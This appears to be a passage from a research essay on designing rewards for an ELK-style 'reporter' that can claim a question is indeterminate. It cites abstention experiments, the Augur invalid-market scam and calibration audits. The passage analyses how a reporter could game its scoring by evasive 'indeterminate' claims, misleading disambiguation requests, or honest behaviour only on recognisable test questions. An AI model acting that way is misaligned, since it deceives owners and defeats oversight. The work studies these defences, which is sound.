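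The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions from CRAG. With Llama, the new method led to more accurate abstention than fixed scores on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy hardly changed (72.6% against 72.7%). This is weak evidence of an improvement, because each result comes from a single training run. The test sets mix questions with unknown answers, missing details, outdated information, false premises and subjective answers. Abstaining is the correct response to all of these, so a high score can't show that a model has identified why a question has no good answer.

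Gao and colleagues' own method also bases the reward for abstaining on the model's failures. An abstention earns +1 if none of the eight responses to a question is right and −1 if any is. The method raised Llama's share of right answers on Natural Questions to 42.7%, with 40.6% abstentions. Both methods suit "I don't know", which is true when the model keeps failing. They would train a no-fact label very badly, because they would reward the reporter most for denying that its hardest questions have answers.

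#### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

Models do not always apply the threshold to each question separately. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a variable penalty for a wrong answer. When the untrained model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so answering and abstaining would have the same expected score at a penalty of 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model kept answering. At four times the penalty, answering has a positive expected score only if *p* is above 0.90. After both training runs at that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of 500 test problems, including every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

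For those problems, *p* was probably high enough to justify an answer. The model seems to have learned a general rule about risk instead of judging each problem. If a reporter learned a similar rule for "indeterminate", it would call easy questions indeterminate as well as hard ones, and the owner would at least notice that something was wrong.

The wording of the options also matters. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews experiments in which adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain too often, and others in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. So designers can't rely on a well-chosen *a* alone, because a prominent "indeterminate" button might lead to more false claims of indeterminacy even if the scores stay the same.

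### Case 2 in the four designs

To compare the designs, suppose that a thief has quickly swapped the diamond and the reporter reads the predictor's computation imperfectly. The reporter gives a 60% probability to "no", the correct answer, and 40% to "yes". The reward for an unrefuted claim of indeterminacy is 0.3, while the expected reward for outputting "no" is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Since 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.65, the reporter gains by evading the question if the design lets it.

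| Design | Evasive output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Third truth value | "Indeterminate" | 0.3 |
| No-fact label | "No fact", with the answer field blank | 0.3 |
| An answer for each meaning | "Same matter: no. Same continuous object: yes." | 0 |
| Request, and the owner replies | "Which do you mean?", then "no" | 0.2 |
| Request, and nobody replies | "Which do you mean?" | 0.3 |

#### A third value or a label

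With a third truth value, the reporter outputs "indeterminate" and gets 0.3 without having to say anything about atoms, thieves or meanings. A judge who can't follow the case therefore has no specific claim to check.

Asking for three probabilities doesn't make the honest report score best, because the quadratic rule rewards forecasting the judges' rulings. If baffled judges rule "indeterminate" half the time and otherwise find the right answer, the report with the highest expected score in this example is 0.2 for "yes", 0.3 for "no" and 0.5 for "indeterminate", while the honest report is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

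The no-fact label gives the reporter the same escape, since it can set the label to 1.0 and leave the answer field blank. This design also offers "not known", which would be an honest response here. But if "no fact" earns a higher reward than "not known", the reporter will use it for every question it would rather not answer. If "not known" earns more, the reporter will use that even in case 4, where the question has no answer. Equal rewards give it no reason to prefer the true label, and Ren and colleagues found that language models struggle to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart anyway. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the question has an answer, as in *Abstain-R1* (2026), which penalises a model for refusing answerable questions. This requires someone to know which questions are answerable.

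#### An answer for each meaning

A reporter that answers separately for "same matter" and "same continuous object" can make the question look indeterminate only by giving different answers under the two meanings. In case 2 both answers are "no", because the fake contains none of the original stone's atoms and abruptly replaced that stone. If the reporter answers "yes" for "same continuous object", it makes a false statement about what happened in the vault. Evidence of the swap would refute that statement without any argument over the word "original".

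The scoring also discourages the reporter from splitting its answers between "yes" and "no". Suppose the judges give +1 or −1 for each meaning and take the average. The reporter considers only two histories, a quick swap and an untouched diamond, and the two meanings agree in both. If it splits its answers, exactly one is right in either history, so it scores 0. Answering "no" twice has an expected score of 0.2. More generally, splitting can never beat giving the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer has an expected score of at least 0.

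This protection depends on who writes the list and how the judges read it. If the reporter can add entries, it might answer "no" for "same matter" and "yes" for "same size, cut and sparkle". The second answer is certainly true, so the average score rises to (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6. If the judges accept any response that contains the right answer, the split list gets a full +1, much as the ambiguous responses in *KARL* avoided a penalty. The reporter could also say that no entry settles the question, which amounts to a no-fact label.

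#### A request for disambiguation

If the reporter asks which meaning the owner intended, it only delays its answer. When she replies "the same atoms", the reporter still has a 60% probability of "no" and an average score of 0.2, because both meanings give the same answer. The request also misleads her. It implies that the answers differ, so she will conclude that her diamond can't simply have been stolen. The reporter has made no false statement, so a judge who looks only for false answers won't catch this.

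Evasion becomes profitable if she might not reply. Let *s* be the probability that she does, and suppose the judges treat an unanswered request like an unrefuted claim. Asking then earns on average

0.2s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 − 0.1s

This is more than 0.2 unless she is certain to reply. If she answers half of her messages, asking earns 0.25, so a penalty of more than 0.05 per request would remove the advantage. She answers no messages while the vault is screening thousands of plans overnight. The designers would have to score an unanswered request at 0.2 or less, or require the reporter to give its best answer for each meaning along with the question.

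## Checking a claim that a question has no answer

A reporter that might be wrong benefits from answering "indeterminate" without justification, because nobody can refute that answer. The designers can't ban it, since the owner needs it in case 4, where someone has slowly replaced the diamond's atoms. They can attach conditions to it, but each condition stops only some false claims.

### Demanding a supporting pair

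When the reporter claims that a question has no determinate answer, the designers could require it to give two more precise versions of the question, the answer to each, and the fact about the vault that makes the answers differ. In case 4 it could output, "Someone gradually replaced the atoms. The answer is no if 'original' means the same matter, and yes if it means the same continuous object." A judge would then test both versions on the agreed clear cases.

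This part of the check works even on questions that nobody can answer, because it concerns only meanings. But the judge has to be independent, because the reporter gains if its claim stands. Bets sometimes need an independent judge too. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "selling" or even a "restaurant". An arbiter resolved the dispute by making the terms more exact.

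In case 2, where a thief quickly swapped the stone for a perfect fake, the reporter could produce a false pair in two ways. It could include a bad precisification, such as "same size, cut and sparkle", which the judge would reject. Or it could keep two good precisifications and falsely claim that someone replaced the atoms gradually, which a judge who checks only meanings can't notice.

The demand still helps, because the claim now includes a statement about events, which evidence can refute. The judge can ask when the replacement began and how many of the old atoms remain, then compare the replies with each other and with the vault's records. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing inconsistent answers in general, but worried that a human simulator could search for a story that is consistent in the way people expect. That worry applies here too, so the pair stops careless evasions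 better than well-constructed ones.

Requiring a supporting pair also blocks some true claims. If there was no thief, "Did the thief come before midnight?" has no supporting pair, so the reporter also needs the option of saying that the question rests on a false presupposition. Judges may also disagree about whether a borderline precisification is admissible. Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each of three judges spots an inadmissible precisification 80% of the time, the majority spots it about 90% of the time. Extra judges don't help with mistakes that all of them make.

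### Paying more for a verified reason

If "indeterminate" always earns the same reward, the reporter gains by using it on any question it would probably get wrong. *Abstain-R1* trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a reward that depends on whether the question has an answer and on the reason the model gives.

| Response | The question has an answer | The question has none |
|---|---|---|
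| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with no reason or a wrong one | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a verified reason | −1 | 1.0 |

Let *u* be the probability that the question has no answer, *p* the probability that the model's answer is right if there is one, and *r* the reward for a true claim. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average, and claiming that the question is unanswerable earns ru − (1 − u). The claim therefore pays better when

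u > (1 + p) / (1 + p + r)

If *p* is 0.5, a bare claim is worth making only when the model gives more than a 0.83 probability to the question being unanswerable. A verified reason lowers the threshold to 0.6. Unlike a flat reward, the expected reward under this scheme depends on that probability, so a model that puts it at zero never gains by claiming there is no answer, even if it has little chance of finding the answer.

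The scheme doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that knows a question has an answer but has no idea what it is should guess. In the vault, that is dangerous when the guess is "yes, the diamond is safe". A reporter would need a separate "not known" output that scores higher than a wrong answer, with the penalty of −1 reserved for a false claim of indeterminacy.

The model first trained on about 4,600 worked examples from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. It then went through reinforcement learning on a mixture of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. A second small model checked whether each reason matched a reference explanation. The researchers then tested the trained model on about 2,900 questions. They also repeated the training with a weaker penalty, with no penalty and with no unanswerable questions. The table shows percentages.

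| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: false "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

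The full scheme taught the model to recognise most unanswerable questions, and the model gave the right reason in about four in five of its correct refusals. Without the penalty, the share of false claims rose from 20.4% to 36.2%. Even with the penalty, the trained model refused one in five answerable questions, slightly more than before training.

At that error rate, the vault's owner would get mostly false flags if few of her questions lacked an answer. Suppose she asks 10,000 questions and 100 have no answer. The reporter would correctly flag 68 of the 100 as unanswerable and falsely flag about 2,020 of the others, so about 97% of its flags would be false. Larger models falsely flag fewer questions even without this training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, refused 8.5% of the answerable questions, but it missed nearly half of the unanswerable ones.

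The reward for explanations contributed less than the rest of the training. Without it, the model still gave the right reason for 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% with it. The model seems to have learned most of what it knew about explaining from the worked examples. When trained without them, it refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 8.5%.

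The results also come from a different kind of question. The researchers define unanswerable questions as ones that are clear in meaning but lack a condition, contain a false premise or ask for something nobody can find out. They exclude questions with unclear wording, and few if any of the rest would resemble case 4. To use the scheme for the vault, designers would need reference explanations for borderline cases, most naturally in the form of supporting pairs. They would also need more than a small language model for verification, because a reporter could learn which reasons the verifier accepts and give them for questions whose answers nobody knows, where it would never receive the penalty of −1.

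### How prediction markets handle questions that fail

Some prediction markets let people earn money from a question that has no clear answer. People in these markets buy shares in the possible outcomes of an event, and shares in the right outcome pay out. Augur, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, has no operator and lets anyone open a market on any subject, so some of its markets have badly worded questions. Augur's first version could resolve these as "invalid" and pay out equally on every outcome.

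Swindlers soon exploited the rule. BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur's Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019) reports that they opened markets with very small mistakes in the description and bet on outcomes that had no chance of winning, because they would get part of the money if the market resolved as invalid. CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers design flaw attack for Augur prediction markets* gives figures for a market with three price ranges. An invalid resolution would make every share worth about 0.33, so buyers of the two unlikely ranges would gain 65% and buyers of the most likely one would lose 46%. Those percentages imply share prices of about 0.20 for each unlikely range and 0.62 for the most likely one.

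The equal payout made a failed question worth more to these bettors than a losing answer, as a flat reward does for an evasive reporter. But Augur's swindlers wrote the questions and put real flaws in them, so "invalid" could be the correct resolution. The vault's reporter doesn't write the questions, and its claim is false in case 2.

A community guide to Augur, *Frequently Asked Questions*, explains why the obvious repair, refunding everybody, was impossible. Traders could exchange shares among themselves outside Augur, so the software had no record of how much each holder had paid. Any other change meant replacing the programs that hold and pay out the money, which The Next Web's *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can't fix 'invalid market' scam without huge update* (2019) describes as a brutal process. The second version came out in July 2020, more than a year after the reports of the scam,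 and was meant to close the loophole, according to The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020).

Augur already had two safeguards. The first was a validity bond, a deposit that a market's creator lost if the market was invalid. The bond was meant to grow as invalid markets became more common. In Brave New Coin's *Augur scam highlights 'code is law' vulnerability of prediction markets*, the developer Joey Krug says that Augur aimed to keep invalid markets to 1% of the total, but the actual rate was 10%. He blamed a single bad actor, because all the misleading markets came from the same address. The article adds that the bond was malfunctioning. The second safeguard was the right to dispute an outcome. Augur's *Trading FAQ* explains that the market's creator typically reports the outcome first, but any user can challenge it by staking enough of Augur's tokens on another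 outcome.

A dispute rule would suit the reporter too. A second AI model could be rewarded for showing that a question the reporter called indeterminate has an answer, and penalized for failing. That model, rather than the owner, would then have to look for false claims. But somebody still has to decide the dispute, and a challenger trained on people's decisions will look for arguments that convince people, whether or not they are correct.

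Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a simpler rule in its competitions. Metaculus says that it alone decides how each question resolves, and that questions it annuls or finds ambiguous no longer count towards the scores. A forecaster heading for a bad score may still benefit from an annulment, but can't cause one by declaring the question ambiguous. For the vault, this suggests that the reporter should only forecast whether a question has an answer, and that someone else should decide whether to remove the question from the scoring.

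In these markets, "invalid" also covers more than indeterminacy. *ZIP-9*, Kliemann's design note on prediction markets, lists unlikely outcomes that the description left out, such as a tie in basketball. A tie is a clear result, and the question fails only because its list of answers is incomplete. A designer who copied the market's "invalid" label would mix such questions with borderline cases.

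### Planting hard questions with known answers

Designers can measure how often the reporter wrongly calls a question indeterminate by mixing in hard questions that have clear answers the designers already know. A team could secretly swap the stone in a test vault, or stage a strange event in which the pedestal sinks into the floor and comes back up with a stone on it.

If the reporter makes false claims on a fraction *e* of planted questions, the chance of seeing none in *n* questions is (1 − e)ⁿ. Detecting a 1% rate with 95% probability therefore takes 299 questions, while a 5% rate takes 59 and a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. If 300 planted questions produce no false claims, a designer can be fairly confident that the rate on questions of that kind is below 1%.

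The phrase "of that kind" matters because a reporter that makes false claims does so mostly on its hardest questions. If only 30 of the 300 planted questions are hard enough to lead it to make false claims, and it makes one on 1% of those, the chance of detecting even one false claim is only 26%. Designers would therefore do better to use questions that baffled people at first but were later settled, for example by testing the stone. At $500 a test, 300 such questions would cost $150,000.

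Planted questions are especially good at exposing a reporter that copies people's puzzlement, since it will output "indeterminate" on the staged pedestal event.

They can also deter false claims during training, if the reporter can't tell which questions are planted. Suppose that an unrefuted claim earns 0.3, a false claim on a planted question earns −1, and a fraction *f* of the hard questions are planted. A false claim then earns on average

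0.3(1 − f) − f = 0.3 − 1.3f

A reporter whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 by answering, so planting more than about 8% of the questions is enough to make claiming that there is no answer score worse on average. If its best answer is no better than a coin toss, answering earns 0 and the designers need to plant about 23%. If they can plant only 1%, the penalty would have to be about 30 instead of 1 to deter this reporter. Such a rare, large penalty is hard to learn from, because the reporter could make dozens of false claims before being penalized.

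The assumption that the reporter can't recognise planted questions may fail as models improve. Christiano and colleagues think that a sufficiently powerful model will probably "know" whether a given input could have appeared in its training data, and may behave very differently on inputs that could not have. A staged theft in a test vault may differ from a real one in many small ways, and a reporter could use any of them to answer honestly during tests and evade questions elsewhere.

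### Auditing the reporter's confidence

Planting catches outright false claims, but a reporter can also exaggerate by smaller amounts. For example, it might never report "indeterminate" with certainty, yet still move 30% of its probability to "no answer" on every hard question. To detect this, a designer has to compare many reported probabilities with what turned out to be true.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, developed such an audit for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories and decline to decide when their confidence is low. Their concern was that an institution could deliberately lower a model's confidence in chosen cases and use the supposed uncertainty as an excuse for not deciding them. The audit has four steps:

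1. An auditor supplies reference data with known labels, and the model labels each case and states its confidence.
2. The audit sorts the cases into bins by confidence, such as 0.4 to 0.5.
3. In each bin, it compares the average confidence with the share of labels that are correct.
4. It raises a flag if the gap in any bin exceeds a limit set in advance.

An honest model that states 45% confidence should be right about 45% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on those questions, its stated doubt is too high.

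In tests on five datasets, the tampering left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed it. The gap in the affected bin was much easier to see. On a collection of photographs where the tampering affected 1% of cases, the model's accuracy fell only from 83.98% to 83.92%, but the gap in the affected bin was 0.58. The average gap over all bins, weighted by size, rose only from 0.07 to 0.18. On a dataset of people's incomes, the gap in the affected bin was only 0.09, small enough to pass a generous limit.

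The audit also keeps the model secret. The institution uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the auditor check that the results came from the actual model without learning anything else about it. This would be useful to an owner who bought her reporter from a company that won't let anyone inspect it. The proofs take less than a second per reference case for small models, but for a larger image model they took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case on a laptop. At that speed, 300 cases take nearly 28 hours, and a language model would be many times larger.

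For the vault, the audit would compare the reported probability that a question has no answer with the share of questions that had none. Suppose the reporter gives about 0.4 to "no answer" on 100 reference questions, and judges who know the facts find that 10 of them lack an answer. The reporter is then overstating the probability by about 0.3. In the design with a separate no-fact label, the auditor can also check the answer field on its own. If the answers are nearly always right where the label is high, the reporter has more information than the label indicates.

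Rabanser and colleagues note that a gap can't show whether anyone intended it, since models are often miscalibrated by accident. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than for the owner, who can distrust the label without knowing the intention. A more serious limit is that the audit only works for cases the reference data covers. The signal weakened as the researchers removed affected cases from that data, and without any such cases the audit has nothing to measure. An auditor who tests the reporter on thefts from jewellers' shops learns little about how it handles the SmartVault's elaborate plans.

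A reporter can pass the audit and still be useless. If 10% of all questions lack an answer and the reporter gives "no answer" a probability of 0.1 every time, its probabilities match the actual rate, but the owner can't tell case 4 from case 2. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes the general point that good calibration, a match between confidence and accuracy, can't correct errors in how a model ranks its cases. The audit therefore needs a second measure, such as how often the reporter gives a higher probability of "no answer" to a borderline question than to a clear one.

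### Treating "indeterminate" as an alarm

The checks so far are meant to make false claims rarer. On safety questions, the system can also keep a false claim from doing much damage by rejecting any plan for which the reporter outputs "indeterminate", just as it rejects plans for which the output is "no". This follows a remark by Christiano and colleagues that ambiguity about people's safety is already a bad sign.

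In case 2 this protects the diamond, because the system drops the plan that would have let the thief in, even though the reporter evades the question. The alarm also removes an incentive like the one in Augur's markets. The SmartVault's planner, unlike the reporter, can choose the events being reported on. If the planner counted "indeterminate" as half as good as "yes", it might favour plans that turn the diamond into a borderline case over plans that risk a plain "no". With the alarm, it gains nothing from making the diamond a borderline case.

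The drawback is that the system also rejects harmless plans. Suppose that 1,000 of the SmartVault's 10,000 plans would clearly keep the diamond safe, and the reporter falsely outputs "indeterminate" for 20% of them, close to the rate in *Abstain-R1*. Losing these 200 good plans hardly matters if the errors are random. If the safe plans are $10 apart in cost, the expected extra cost is only $2.50, because the cheapest safe plan usually survives and a near equivalent usually replaces it when it doesn't.

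The errors are unlikely to be random, though. An evasive reporter makes its false claims about the plans that people find hardest to follow, and those may be the only plans that can stop a skilled thief. If the reporter calls all of them indeterminate, the system falls back on simple plans that the owner could have thought of herself, which defeats the main reason for having an AI operate the vault. There may also be only one plan available, or no time to look for another.

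The alarm also needs a starting situation in which the question has a clear answer. If a thief has already replaced 60% of the atoms, "Is the original diamond in the vault?" may be indeterminate under every plan, including doing nothing. The alarm would then go off for every plan and would not help the system choose. The owner has to ask a narrower question, such as whether anyone will replace any more atoms. The same problem would arise in choosing a treatment for a patient who is neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill.

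Christiano and colleagues do not expect a reporter to flag some changes, because the abnormality may involve concepts that the observer lacks. They imagine, for example, tiny machines in a man's neurons that influence his behaviour in a way that looks random to the observer. If the man is asked to pick a number from 1 to 10, they would accept "randomness" as the explanation for his choice even if the machines produced it.

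### When the penalty is too high

Designers who worry about false claims may be tempted to keep raising the penalty, but this eventually suppresses true claims as well. With a penalty of *c* for every false claim, the threshold in the scheme from *Abstain-R1* becomes

u > (c + p) / (c + p + r)

The table shows how sure the reporter must be that a question has no answer before making that claim is worthwhile, if *p* is 0.5 and someone catches every false claim.

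| Penalty for a false claim | Bare claim | Claim with a verified reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

Judges disagree about borderline cases, so a reporter will seldom be 99% sure about one. Suppose the predictor is certain about every atom in case 4, but the reporter gives only a 90% probability to the judges ruling that the question has no answer. At a penalty of 10 or more, the reporter's best response is a definite "yes" or "no", even with a perfect supporting pair. The owner then sees what looks like an ordinary answer and doesn't learn that there was a decision to make.

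The experiments with *Abstain-R1* did not reach that point. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 slightly improved the handling of unanswerable questions, and the researchers tested nothing higher. But in the run trained without unanswerable questions, where "I don't know" could only lose points, the model answered more than 95% of the unanswerable questions as though they had answers. It also had the highest accuracy of any run on answerable questions, at 67.5%, so a designer who looked only at those would have preferred it.

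Prediction markets carry the same risk. CryptoSlate reports that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, cited only one past example of the flaw in Augur. The example was a market with deliberately vague wording and a possible conflict of dates, and it resolved normally. This may show that the community can cope with bad questions, as the article suggests, but the community may also have given a definite outcome to a question that had none.

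Another policy, based on Augur's growing bond, needs no questions with known answers. The designers could cut the reward for "indeterminate" whenever the reporter uses it on more than, say, 1% of questions. This would restrain a reporter that answers "indeterminate" to everything. But if a slow thief targets every diamond in the city, the share of borderline questions will rise, and the rule would discourage true claims when owners need them. It would be better for people to investigate a sudden rise in claims than to lower the reward automatically.

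A better protection against forced answers is to plant borderline questions too. If independent judges agree that a few hundred of them are indeterminate, a definite answer to one counts as an error, just as "indeterminate" does on a clear question. The designers can then raise the penalty for false claims of indeterminacy until such claims are rare, and stop when true ones start to disappear. Scoring the reporter's probabilities with the quadratic rule, instead of scoring a single chosen output, also avoids the threshold.

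### What people can't verify

Planted questions, reference data and verified reasons all depend on somebody knowing the truth, so they cover only what people can verify. The vault needs a reporter for the cases people can't verify. This gap matters in the worst case, when the reporter's behaviour changes exactly where the checks end.

Two reporters can give identical outputs on every question that people can verify but differ on other questions. One might output "indeterminate" only when the facts that the predictor has worked out don't settle whether the concept applies. The other might also output "indeterminate" whenever no human investigation could ever establish the answer. They would pass the same planted tests, have the same calibration and earn the same rewards, so no number of planted questions could distinguish them. ELK as a whole has the same difficulty distinguishing the direct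 translator from the human simulator.

Staged thefts let people verify more answers, but there is still a limit to what they can verify. Christiano and colleagues discuss a human operator who hacks the camera through a software flaw that other people don't know about. A reporter that reasons as well as it can in human terms will also find the flaw, since a person was able to, and will answer correctly. It passes the test without translating the predictor's knowledge. If the SmartVault later uses a form of tampering that no person could have thought of, the same reporter may not detect it.

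The supporting pair and the alarm are still useful beyond that limit. A judge can reject "same size, cut and sparkle" as a precisification without knowing anything about the vault, and the alarm blocks a plan even if nobody can check the claim that triggered it. But neither can detect an invented history that comes with two admissible precisifications, and the alarm doesn't protect against a false "yes".

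To close the gap, training would have to favour the honest reporter even when a dishonest one scores equally well on everything people can check. Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to do this in 2021. Among other ideas, they tried penalising reporters that were complex or slow to compute their answers, but for each idea they described a situation in which training might still favour the dishonest reporter.
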